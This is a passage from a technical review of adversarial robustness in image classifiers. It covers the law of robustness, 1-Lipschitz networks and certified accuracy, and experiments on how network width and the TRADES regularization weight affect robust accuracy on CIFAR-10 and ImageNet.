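For a network with D layers, the general bound weakens to √(Nd/(DP)). If D is about as large as P, the law requires only about √(Nd) parameters instead of about Nd, which helps reconcile it with the lower bounds for robust memorization that were as low as √(Nd). By this formula, a deep network could fit the data smoothly with fewer parameters than a shallow, wide one, but the advantage almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth gives this benefit.

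The law also applies to a large network after it is compressed. If only s of the P weights are non-zero, the bound depends on s log P instead of P, so the size of the original network has only a logarithmic effect.

### Data without isoperimetry

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and proves a lower bound of about γ√(N/P) for any inputs within distance 1 of the origin, in any norm. The paper presents this as support for the two-layer conjecture, but the conjecture is stated in terms of hidden units rather than parameters, so the bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

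Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that about N parameters may be enough for a smooth fit to general data. However, their weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, γ√(N/P), doesn't show that fewer parameters are sufficient. It also adds very little here because, as Peter notes, they prove that fitting below the noise level takes about γ²N parameters in any case. The bound is exactly 1 at P = γ²N and smaller for larger P. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Robustness* why such a bound is uninformative. A function with outputs between −1 and 1 can't stray far from its average anyway, so over a region of diameter 2, smoothness limits it further only if the Lipschitz constant is below 1.

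Peter proves that the full √(Nd/P) bound still holds under a weaker kind of concentration. The distribution can have exponential tails, which are heavier than Gaussian ones, provided that P times its logarithmic factor is at most 61N. Some condition of this kind is necessary, though the constant may not have to be 61. WRN-28-10 has 730 parameters for each CIFAR-10 training image, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

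Wu, Huang and Zhang also prove a lower bound of about γN^(1/d) that applies to models of any size. Among N points in a d-dimensional ball, some must be within about N^(−1/d) of each other, and a function that fits their different noisy labels must be steep. The paper concludes that a very large dataset makes a smooth fit impossible, and suggests that reducing the training data may sometimes improve robustness.

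For CIFAR-10, N^(1/d) is 1.004, and more images would barely raise it. The bound also applies only to models that fit the noise. The bound is therefore a poor reason to discard data. Experiments also support keeping it, since 500,000 extra images raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points.

### From smooth scores to classes

With squared error, a model's outputs have to be close to labels between −1 and 1, which fixes their scale. Bubeck and Sellke extend the law to any bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the output. They prove that the gap between training and test loss is at most about L√(P/(Nd)), apart from logarithms and a sampling term. Training loss can therefore be far below test loss only if L is at least about √(Nd/P). The law is thus also a generalization bound, and for a fixed P the bound is smaller for smoother models.

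But L is a poor measure for classifiers, since rescaling the scores changes it without changing any answer. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use class stability, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary. For M classifiers on inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, suppose one has a training error at least γ below the lowest test error in the family. They prove that its class stability is then at most about

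$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{Nd}}$$

as long as log M is at least N and the classifiers meet a mild condition on their decision regions. (There is also a floor of about 1/√d, below which the bound can't go.) With log M about equal to N, the average distance is at most about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10's dimension. A distance that doesn't shrink with d requires log M to be about Nd.

The theorem for weights that vary continuously bounds only the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which can be much smaller than the real distance to the boundary. In practice, though, a network with 32-bit weights belongs to a finite family with log M of at most 22P, so the first theorem can apply to it.

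Von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to at least 99% training accuracy, then attacked each image at increasing radii until the network's prediction changed. The average radius needed to change the prediction rose with width, including in MNIST networks whose units could output only two values.

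For the eight-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the distance leveled off at the larger widths. The widest network has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of Nd. The theoretical upper limit on class stability is still rising at that size, so something other than the law must have stopped the increase. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the stability of the best classifier they could represent.

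These experiments are only indirect evidence about adversarial training because they don't use it. Class stability also includes distances for misclassified inputs, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%. The distances were estimated using attacks, so they may be too large.

In another experiment, they trained four-layer networks on normally distributed 784-dimensional inputs. With small input variance, stability rose with width and then leveled off, but with large variance it fell at the largest widths. They attribute the drop to weaker concentration, and note that confirming this would take experiments with more widths and harder datasets.

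This difference more likely comes from training than from the law, because the scale of the inputs affects how gradient descent behaves from given starting weights. The law doesn't predict the difference, since multiplying every input by ten multiplies both the distances and √c by ten and leaves the limit's dependence on width unchanged.

### Robust error on new data

The law concerns the training error on unmodified inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection to robust test error as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a first step. An attack of radius ε changes the output by at most Lε, so a function that fits below the noise level has

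$$\text{robust training error}\ \le\ \big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma}+L\varepsilon\big)^2,\qquad \text{robust test error}\ \ge\ \sigma^2$$

where both errors are average squared errors under attack. With σ² = 0.36, an exact fit and Lε = 0.1, the training error is at most 0.01 but the test error is at least 0.36. Smoothness therefore keeps the robust training error low but can't prevent a large gap if the model has fitted the noise.

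More and colleagues then compare this gap with the largest gap possible for functions with Lipschitz constant L. They report that, over all such functions, L must be at least of order N^(1/d), the same as on clean data. When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, their lower bound also depends on ε.

The dependence on ε seems to come from the inequality above, which both cases use, and not from the restriction to a small loss. The bound also weakens as ε grows, because a steep function can have a high robust training error and hence no gap. The clean N^(1/d) bound applies to the same functions at any ε, so the new result doesn't raise the required Lipschitz constant by more than a constant factor. The work connects smoothness to robust generalization, but neither bound contains P, so it doesn't yet show how many parameters robust generalization requires.

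### Large networks can still be steep

The law gives a necessary condition for smoothness. A network with too few parameters can't fit noisy labels smoothly, but a larger network can still fit them with a very steep function. Adding parameters lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee that training will find a function near that minimum. Building a fixed Lipschitz constant into the architecture guarantees smoothness, but the network may then need more capacity.

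Peter, and also von Berg and colleagues, cite 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues showing that two kinds of model can have the same number of parameters but very different robustness. In random-features models, predictions remained sensitive to small input changes however many parameters the model had. In certain models of lazy training, where the weights stay close to their initial values, sensitivity fell to the level the law allows once P reached about Nd.

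The global Lipschitz constant also depends only on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope, so a large Lipschitz constant doesn't mean that a network is fragile at most inputs. An attacker who starts from a photograph can exploit only the slope near that photograph, which is bounded by the local Lipschitz constant. There is even evidence that greater width raises local Lipschitz constants in adversarially trained networks.

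## The capacity cost of enforcing a Lipschitz limit

Adversarial training makes a network less steep near its training images but sets no limit elsewhere. A 1-Lipschitz network is designed so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 everywhere. The law of robustness implies that such a network can't fit noisy labels closely if it has too few parameters, so the limit may require a larger network. Researchers disagree about whether the limit restricts which classifiers a network can represent or only makes good ones harder to find.

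### Multiplying the layers' norms

If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. In general, for a network F made of layers f₁ to f_K,

$$\operatorname{Lip}(F)\le \prod_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Lip}(f_k)$$

In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

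The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is over a million and the true constant is still 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) notes that for ordinary networks the product is often too large to guarantee a useful radius.

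Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. They only rotate or reflect their input, so they preserve all distances, and any number of them in sequence has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train them. The first penalizes the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which makes the weight matrix W approximately, but not exactly, orthogonal. The second trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights. In two dimensions, this is a rotation by the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ, so it is orthogonal whatever their values. The third changes the optimizer so that every update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

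An orthogonal matrix with m rows and columns has m² entries, but only m(m − 1)/2 of them can vary independently, so orthogonality removes more than half of a layer's degrees of freedom. The loss can be greater for convolutions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a filter acting on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The other eight weights of a 3 × 3 filter must then be zero, and the filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Filters that mix channels have more freedom. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so designers have to replace or modify them.

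### From margin to guaranteed radius

Dividing the margin by 2L gives a guaranteed radius when L limits each class score separately, as it does in the ℓ∞ norm. The divisor is smaller if L is a Euclidean limit on the whole list of scores, F. The most harmful change of length r then lowers the highest score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which closes the gap between them by at most √2 × L × r. The predicted class y therefore can't change within a radius of

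$$r=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Computing this radius takes one forward pass and no attack. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, but it guarantees that no change smaller than about 0.24 alters the prediction.

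The guarantee depends on computing L correctly. A common method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which faulty code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks could succeed within that radius.

### Accurate classifiers and useful certificates

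Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent accurate classifiers. Any ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. They also prove that if two classes are separated by a positive distance, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies them without error. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels and reached 99.96% training accuracy. This is consistent with the law of robustness, because accuracy only requires the correct class to have the highest score, even if the margin is tiny.

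One study attributes much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which is low only when the network produces large scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't produce them. If a two-class network gets every input right with a score of 0.1, its loss is 0.644, barely better than the 0.693 for guessing. Multiplying the scores by 100 inside the loss lowers it to 0.00005 without changing any prediction. With a suitable multiplier, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

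Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed the same thing with one architecture and two settings of the loss. On CIFAR-10, one setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius.

So the limit on L doesn't prevent accuracy, but it may prevent large certificates. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that it does in the ℓ∞ norm for standard networks, which alternate weighted sums with an activation applied to each unit separately. One example uses the points from Kim and colleagues' minimum-width proof, labeling the origin −1 and the d unit vectors 1. The classes are 1 apart, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz function can certify a radius of 1/2.

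To keep each layer 1-Lipschitz in this norm, the absolute weights entering each unit may add up to at most 1. Moving from the origin to the j-th unit vector changes only input j, so it changes a first-layer unit by at most its j-th weight. Averaged over all d choices of j, the change is at most 1/d. A unit in the next layer adds up such changes with weights that again total at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d, and the same holds for every later layer. If the output is at most −m at the origin and at least m at every unit vector, then 2m can't exceed 1/d, and the certified radius is at most

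$$m\le\frac{1}{2d}$$

For 3,072 inputs, this is 0.00016 instead of 0.5. The argument doesn't depend on width or depth, so adding parameters can't help. Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound, on suitable data, for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many inputs equal 1.

The result of Zhang and colleagues is compatible with that of Béthune and colleagues. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the largest input and compare it with 1/2. This classifies the dataset correctly under any change smaller than 1/2. Scaling down the network's weights until every layer meets the Lipschitz limit leaves its predictions unchanged. The network is then robust to changes of almost 1/2, but its layer norms certify robustness only to changes of 0.00016. Their result therefore limits what layer norms can certify, not accuracy or actual robustness.

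### Paying for certificates with depth and width

Sorting can remove this limit. Taking the larger of two numbers is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and the popular MaxMin activation sorts its units in pairs. Finding the largest of 3,072 numbers by repeatedly comparing pairs and keeping the larger of each takes 12 rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with log₂ d layers or fewer can't approximate the largest of d numbers, however wide it is, and that some Boolean functions need a depth proportional to d. But deep MaxMin networks are hard to train, and earlier researchers had used no more than four layers.

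A unit that outputs the largest difference between its input and a stored list of numbers needs much less depth. Two layers of such units can represent any Boolean function. Zhang and colleagues generalized this design in SortNet. On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 56.94% at 2/255. It has six layers, with 5,120 units per hidden layer, and about 120 million parameters.

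In the Euclidean norm, shortcuts can make up for the weakness of ReLU. Brau and colleagues describe a 1-Lipschitz residual layer that, for a single input, can compute

$$x-2\max(0,x)=-|x|$$

A stack of norm-limited ReLU layers without shortcuts can't represent the absolute value function with its full slope. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that has a single output. Nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs, such as a ten-class classifier.

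A network may need many more units to certify a robustness radius than to be robust at that radius. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which two hidden units are enough for a robust boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took about a hundred times as many. A 1-Lipschitz function gives the largest certificates when its value equals the distance to the boundary. Around a sharp corner, the points at a fixed distance form an arc, which a ReLU network has to approximate with straight pieces. Leino warns against extrapolating from this toy example, and fewer extra units are needed where the corners are wider.

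### Do 1-Lipschitz networks underfit?

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, argue that these networks underfit in practice. They started from LiResNet, a residual network that had gained little from blocks beyond about the first dozen, even though at that size it couldn't overfit CIFAR-10's training images. They suspect that small errors in the layers' bounds multiply. If each block stretches distances by 5% less than its bound, the network uses 54% of its permitted slope after 12 blocks but only 8% after 50.

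They improved the network in steps, measuring certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255:

| Change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels | 70.0% |
| Add 8 fully connected layers | 73.4% |
| Make the existing final layers orthogonal | 74.5% |
| Make the 8 added layers orthogonal, with shortcuts | 75.6% |
| Use better generated images, and more of them | 78.1% |

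The added layers improved the result by 3.4 points, which supports their view that the network lacked capacity. But doubling the layers from 8 to 16 gained only another 0.3 points, while better control of the Lipschitz constant gained 2.2 points without adding layers. Generated data had a larger effect than either change, raising the final network's result from 69.2% with real images alone to 78.1% when three quarters of each batch were generated. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier to classify, so the network uses less of its capacity on difficult ones.

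Prach and Lampert found that capacity was not the bottleneck. They trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using a loss that encouraged large margins. Its certified accuracy was almost perfect on training images, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but much lower on test images. Their convolutional network, trained with augmentation, reached a certified accuracy of 93% on training images and 62% on test images at a radius of 36/255. These networks had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images, so LiResNet's difficulty may have come from its design or training.

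Their evidence points to a shortage of data. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, with total computation held constant. They also found that much of the useful information in the images lies in variations too small for a robust classifier to use. When they removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, 2% of the variance remained. A standard network reached 85% test accuracy on what was left, but the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy was 9%. A robust classifier has to learn from the larger variations, which seem to generalize less easily.

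Network size can matter more when the dataset is larger. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size on up to a million generated images, and the gains from adding images eventually faded. They expect larger models to benefit from much more data, and cite the 78.1% reached by Hu and colleagues as proof that further gains are possible. But that result also involved a different architecture and better-filtered images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), also recommends larger networks when generated data is available, although the number of training epochs had a more consistent effect.

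### Scaling to two billion parameters

LipNeXt, the 2026 design of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, replaces convolutions with simple shifts between orthogonal matrices. Its results on CIFAR-10 show how size and data interact. All the certified accuracies in this table are for ℓ2 radii:

| Parameters and training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, real only | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
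| 256 million, real only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Trained on real images only, the larger network did worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Béthune and colleagues suggested that even enormous 1-Lipschitz networks wouldn't risk overfitting, because their generalization bound doesn't depend on network size. The bound may be too loose to rule out overfitting with 50,000 images. Adding generated images improved the 256-million-parameter network by 11.6 points at radius 108/255, and doubling its size then added only 0.9.

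To compare width and depth, Hu and colleagues used 400 ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 radius of 1. Each row here doubles the number of parameters, which follows from the block design:

| Parameters | Certified accuracy, 32 blocks, increasing width | Certified accuracy, 2,048 channels, increasing depth |
|---|---|---|
| About 67 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| About 135 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| About 270 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
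| About 540 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| About 1.1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of width added nearly two points, but adding blocks beyond 64 did not help. The depth result is less certain than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues also compared networks at a fixed budget of about a billion parameters, and there they report 28.9% for the same 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, 2.1 points more than in the table. The best network at that budget had 32 blocks, but it beat the one with 64 by only 0.4 points.

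On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and from 40.3% to 41.2% at 36/255. BRONet, an older network with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% at 36/255 when trained with generated images. The designs differ, but the result suggests that data can replace many parameters here too.

### What adversarial training avoids paying for

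An adversarially trained network only has to give the right answer within ε of an image. Its scores can change abruptly in the space between differently labelled images. A 1-Lipschitz network has to build up its margin across that space at a rate limited everywhere by the same constant. This can take extra units even when the decision boundary is simple, as in Leino's example.

The best direct comparison is on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, without extra training images. SortNet reached 40.39% certified accuracy with about 120 million parameters, while Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 50.80% accuracy under attack with 36.5 million. Some of the ten-point gap may come from the different measures, since certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

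The gap is also large in the ℓ2 norm. LipNeXt certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 108/255, using 512 million parameters and generated images. Rice and colleagues reached 71.6% accuracy under PGD at the larger radius of 128/255 by adversarially training on the original images with early stopping.

However, parameter count is a poor measure of the total computation. Training a 1-Lipschitz network skips the attack that takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. LipNeXt's billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters.

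## Whether wider networks are more robust

Adversarial training puts no fixed limit on a network's slope, so widening the network could make its answers either more or less stable under attack. The law of robustness seems to imply that width helps, because larger networks can fit noisy data more smoothly. Wu and colleagues, however, found that when networks were trained with TRADES at the same regularization weight λ, wider ones classified more clean images correctly but changed their answers more often under attack.

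### Correct images and stable images

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted change to the image alters the answer. Wu and colleagues separate these two conditions. They call an image stable if the network gives the same answer throughout the perturbation radius, even if that answer is wrong, and they define perturbation stability as the share of test images that are stable.

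At λ = 6, their WRN-34-10 had a clean accuracy of 84.90%, a perturbation stability of 67.25% and a robust accuracy of 54.18%. Subtracting the robust images from the stable ones leaves 13.07% that were stable but wrong. The same arithmetic divides the test images into four groups for each width:

| Widening factor (λ = 6) | Correct and stable | Correct, not stable | Wrong but stable | Wrong, not stable |
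|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 28.5% | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 30.0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 30.7% | 13.1% | 2.0% |

A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and networks gradually lose stability during training as they learn to tell images apart. Wu and colleagues found that robust overfitting came mainly from falling stability, not falling clean accuracy. They argue that the real tradeoff is between clean accuracy and stability, which together determine robust accuracy. Training with extra unlabelled images improved both, so the tradeoff isn't rigid.

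### Three widths and six regularization weights

Researchers often tuned λ on a small network and reused the value on a large one, because each trial on a wide network takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues had done this with λ = 6 for TRADES. To test the practice, Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34 on CIFAR-10 with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, which give roughly 0.5, 12 and 46 million parameters. They used six values of λ and trained each combination three times, for 100 epochs. To limit robust overfitting, they halved the learning rate after every epoch from the 75th onwards. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

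| λ | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 | Stability, width 1 | Stability, width 5 | Stability, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |
| 9 | 48.01% | 55.34% | 55.29% | 71.92% | 70.66% | 69.08% |
| 12 | 47.87% | 55.61% | 55.98% | 73.33% | 72.00% | 70.18% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% | 73.79% | 72.87% | 70.87% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% | 74.63% | 73.77% | 72.04% |
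| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% | 75.17% | 74.15% | 72.11% |

At λ = 6, widths 5 and 10 had effectively the same robust accuracy, although width 10 has four times as many parameters. The difference of 0.27 points was smaller than the spread of the three runs at width 10 (±0.39). With the best λ for each width, robust accuracy rose from 48.01% at width 1 (λ = 9) to 55.61% at width 5 (λ = 12) and 56.43% at width 10 (λ = 18). Stability fell with width at every λ.

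The exact best values of λ are less certain than the trend. At width 1, the results for λ = 6, 9 and 12 were within 0.2 points of each other, and at width 5 every value from 9 to 21 gave about the same result. But raising λ above 6 clearly helped the two wider networks, by as much as 1.2 points at width 5 and 2.25 at width 10.

The trend occurs because wide networks lose less clean accuracy for the same gain in stability. Between λ = 6 and λ = 18, the width-1 network lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 5.3 points of stability, so its robust accuracy fell. The width-10 network lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 4.8 points of stability.

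Wu and colleagues ran the same test on ordinary PGD training, where λ = 1 gives the usual min-max objective. At λ = 1, robust accuracy rose from 47.99% at width 1 to 50.12% at width 10. Mądry and colleagues got the same 2.1-point gain from making their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. When Wu and colleagues chose the best λ for each width, the gain was 6.5 points (from 49.24% to 55.78%), so Mądry and colleagues' experiment may have understated the benefit of width.

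However, the 55.78% is somewhat doubtful. It comes from λ = 2, the largest value tested. Between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2, robust accuracy at width 10 rose by 2.1 points, although clean accuracy and stability both changed by about 0.1 or less. Without this result, the best robust accuracy at width 10 would be 53.65%, below the 54.36% at width 5.

### Wrong answers that count as stable

At λ = 6, the width-10 network was stable on 87% of the images it got wrong but only 64% of those it got right. This is surprising because misclassified images tend to lie near a decision boundary. The attack is probably the reason. Standard PGD raises the loss for the correct label, and when the answer is already wrong, this often makes the network more confident in that answer instead of changing it. Wu and colleagues describe no separate attack for such images, so their stability figures are probably too high,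 especially for narrow networks, which make more mistakes.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images on which a network is stable. With TRADES at λ = 6, this share was 62.7% at width 1, 64.5% at width 5 and 63.8% at width 10. Width 1 had the lowest share and width 5 the highest at all six values of λ. Overall stability therefore falls from width 1 to width 5 only because the narrow network makes more stable mistakes. From width 5 to width 10, the share itself falls by about one point.

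With ordinary PGD training at λ = 1, the share falls from 62.1% to 59.3% and then 58.5% as the networks get wider. This doesn't prove that widening a network makes any given image less stable, because wide networks also classify some harder images correctly, and these are probably easier to push across a decision boundary. Comparing the widths only on images that all three networks classify correctly would remove this effect.

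### Stronger attacks favour the wider network

Wu and colleagues also ran three other attacks: Carlini–Wagner and two of the four parts of AutoAttack, called FAB (which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer) and Square (which makes random changes). The table compares single networks under each attack:

| Attack | Width 5, λ = 6 | Width 10, λ = 6 | Width 5, λ = 12 | Width 10, λ = 18 |
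|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50% | 54.23% | 55.56% | 56.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.14% | 54.02% | 53.28% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% | 52.55% | 54.06% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% | 56.88% | 58.04% |

At λ = 6, width 10 is worse than width 5 only under PGD, and is 0.6 to 0.9 points better under the other three attacks. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the wider network is 0.25 points worse under PGD but 1.0 point better under FAB. The tie at λ = 6 is therefore partly due to the choice of attack. The non-PGD margins are small for single networks, but they all favor the wider one.

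Retuning λ still raised accuracy under FAB by 1.4 points at width 10. On CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy at width 10 rose from 30.48% at λ = 6 to 32.98% at λ = 18. The gain was much smaller in DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of the earlier ones. The best λ for the wide DenseNet was 12, which beat λ = 6 by only 0.3 points under PGD.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared two widths of a 50-layer network after a faster form of adversarial training with λ = 1. The wider network was less stable but had much higher clean and robust accuracy, so a fixed λ doesn't always cancel the benefit of width.

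### The local Lipschitz constant in lazy training

To explain the lower stability, Wu and colleagues look at the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how much an attacker can raise it. They bound this constant for a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units:

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x', y)\|_2 = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

This holds with high probability at every point x′ within Euclidean distance ε of a given image. They conclude that the local Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the width.

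The setting comes from *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019). The initial weights are random, with variance 1 in the output layer and 2/m elsewhere. Training never changes the first and last layers, and it keeps every other weight matrix within R/√m of its starting value. This is lazy training, in which the network stays close to a linear function of its weights.

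The proof writes the slope of the network as a product of the output weights, the other weight matrices and the on-off pattern of the ReLU units. The m output weights form a vector of length about √m. At the start of training, the other layers can stretch this vector by at most a factor of about √H, which gives √(mH). Training and the attack can then change the slope by at most about

$$\Big(\frac{R}{\sqrt m}+\varepsilon\Big)^{1/3} H^2\sqrt{m\log m}$$

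which the conditions of the lemma keep below the first term.

But √(mH) is an upper bound, and a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the slope itself grows. At the start of training, it doesn't. Follow the vector of output weights back towards the input. Each hidden layer leaves its length about the same on average, because the variance of 2/m makes up for the half of the units that are off. The first layer, however, takes it from m units down to d input values and shrinks it by a factor of about √(d/m). The slope is then about

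$$\sqrt{m}\times\sqrt{d/m}=\sqrt{d}$$

and the width cancels. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs this is about 55, whether each layer has ten thousand units or a million.

In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for the global Lipschitz constant, using the same distribution of initial weights. For very wide networks without biases (the constants added to each unit's input), the upper and lower bounds on the Euclidean constant are both of order √(d ln(eH)), so it doesn't depend on width and hardly depends on depth. With biases, their upper bound contains the square root of the logarithm of the width, which still grows far more slowly than √m. These results cover only untrained networks. Training might make wide networks steeper, but the lemma of Wu and colleagues doesn't show that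 it does, because it bounds the change only from above.

The conditions of the lemma are also far from ordinary training. It requires

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt m}+\varepsilon \le \frac{c}{H^6(\log m)^3}$$

for some small constant c. For 34 layers of 640 units, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁻¹² even if c is 1. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1, and on that scale the usual CIFAR-10 attack has a length of roughly 0.06. The lemma also doesn't contain λ, so it can't explain why the best λ depends on width.

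During TRADES training, Wu and colleagues recorded the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient over the ten attack steps. This is the right norm for an ℓ∞ attack, and it was generally larger in wider networks. But robustness depends on the size of the gradient relative to the margin, which is the difference between the scores of different classes. The wider networks were also more accurate, so some of the increase in the gradient may reflect larger margins. Dividing each gradient norm by the margin would show how much.

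### Other theory about very wide networks

Gao and colleagues had used the lazy setting to argue for wider networks. They proved that if the network is wide enough, adversarial training brings the loss against the training attack close to the lowest robust loss achievable near the starting weights. The width they require includes a term of order d², where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that term is about 9 million units per layer. Wu and colleagues adapted this proof to explain a possible drawback of width.

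Lazy training may be a poor model of robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) showed that lazily trained networks can generalize well to clean data and still be vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step. Networks trained with PGD withstand much stronger attacks.

Width need not be harmful, even within the lazy regime. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies regression with very wide networks on inputs of fixed dimension. With early stopping, their error under attack falls at the best possible rate as the number of examples grows. But the error under attack diverges for the smoothest function in the lazy model that fits every training example exactly. Both solutions use the same width, so the harm comes from fitting the noise.

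The guarantee in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) is less favourable to width, because its generalization bound shrinks to zero only if the width grows more slowly than the number of training examples. It also requires early stopping. The paper leaves open whether excess width hurts robustness in practice. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) revises the theory of Wu and colleagues and concludes that width reduces average robustness in underparametrized networks and improves it in overparametrized ones.

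### Adjusting λ during training

Trying six values of λ on a wide network means training it six times. Wu and colleagues avoid this with Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which changes λ automatically as the network trains. They assume that the best balance between the two parts of the loss, expressed as a ratio, is about the same at every width, even though the best λ is not. The method has these steps:

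1. Tune λ by hand on a thin network, which is cheap. At the end of training, record ζ, the clean loss divided by the rise in loss under attack. With a widening factor of 0.5, the best λ was 6 and ζ was 30.
2. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
3. For each batch, attack the images and compute the same ratio.
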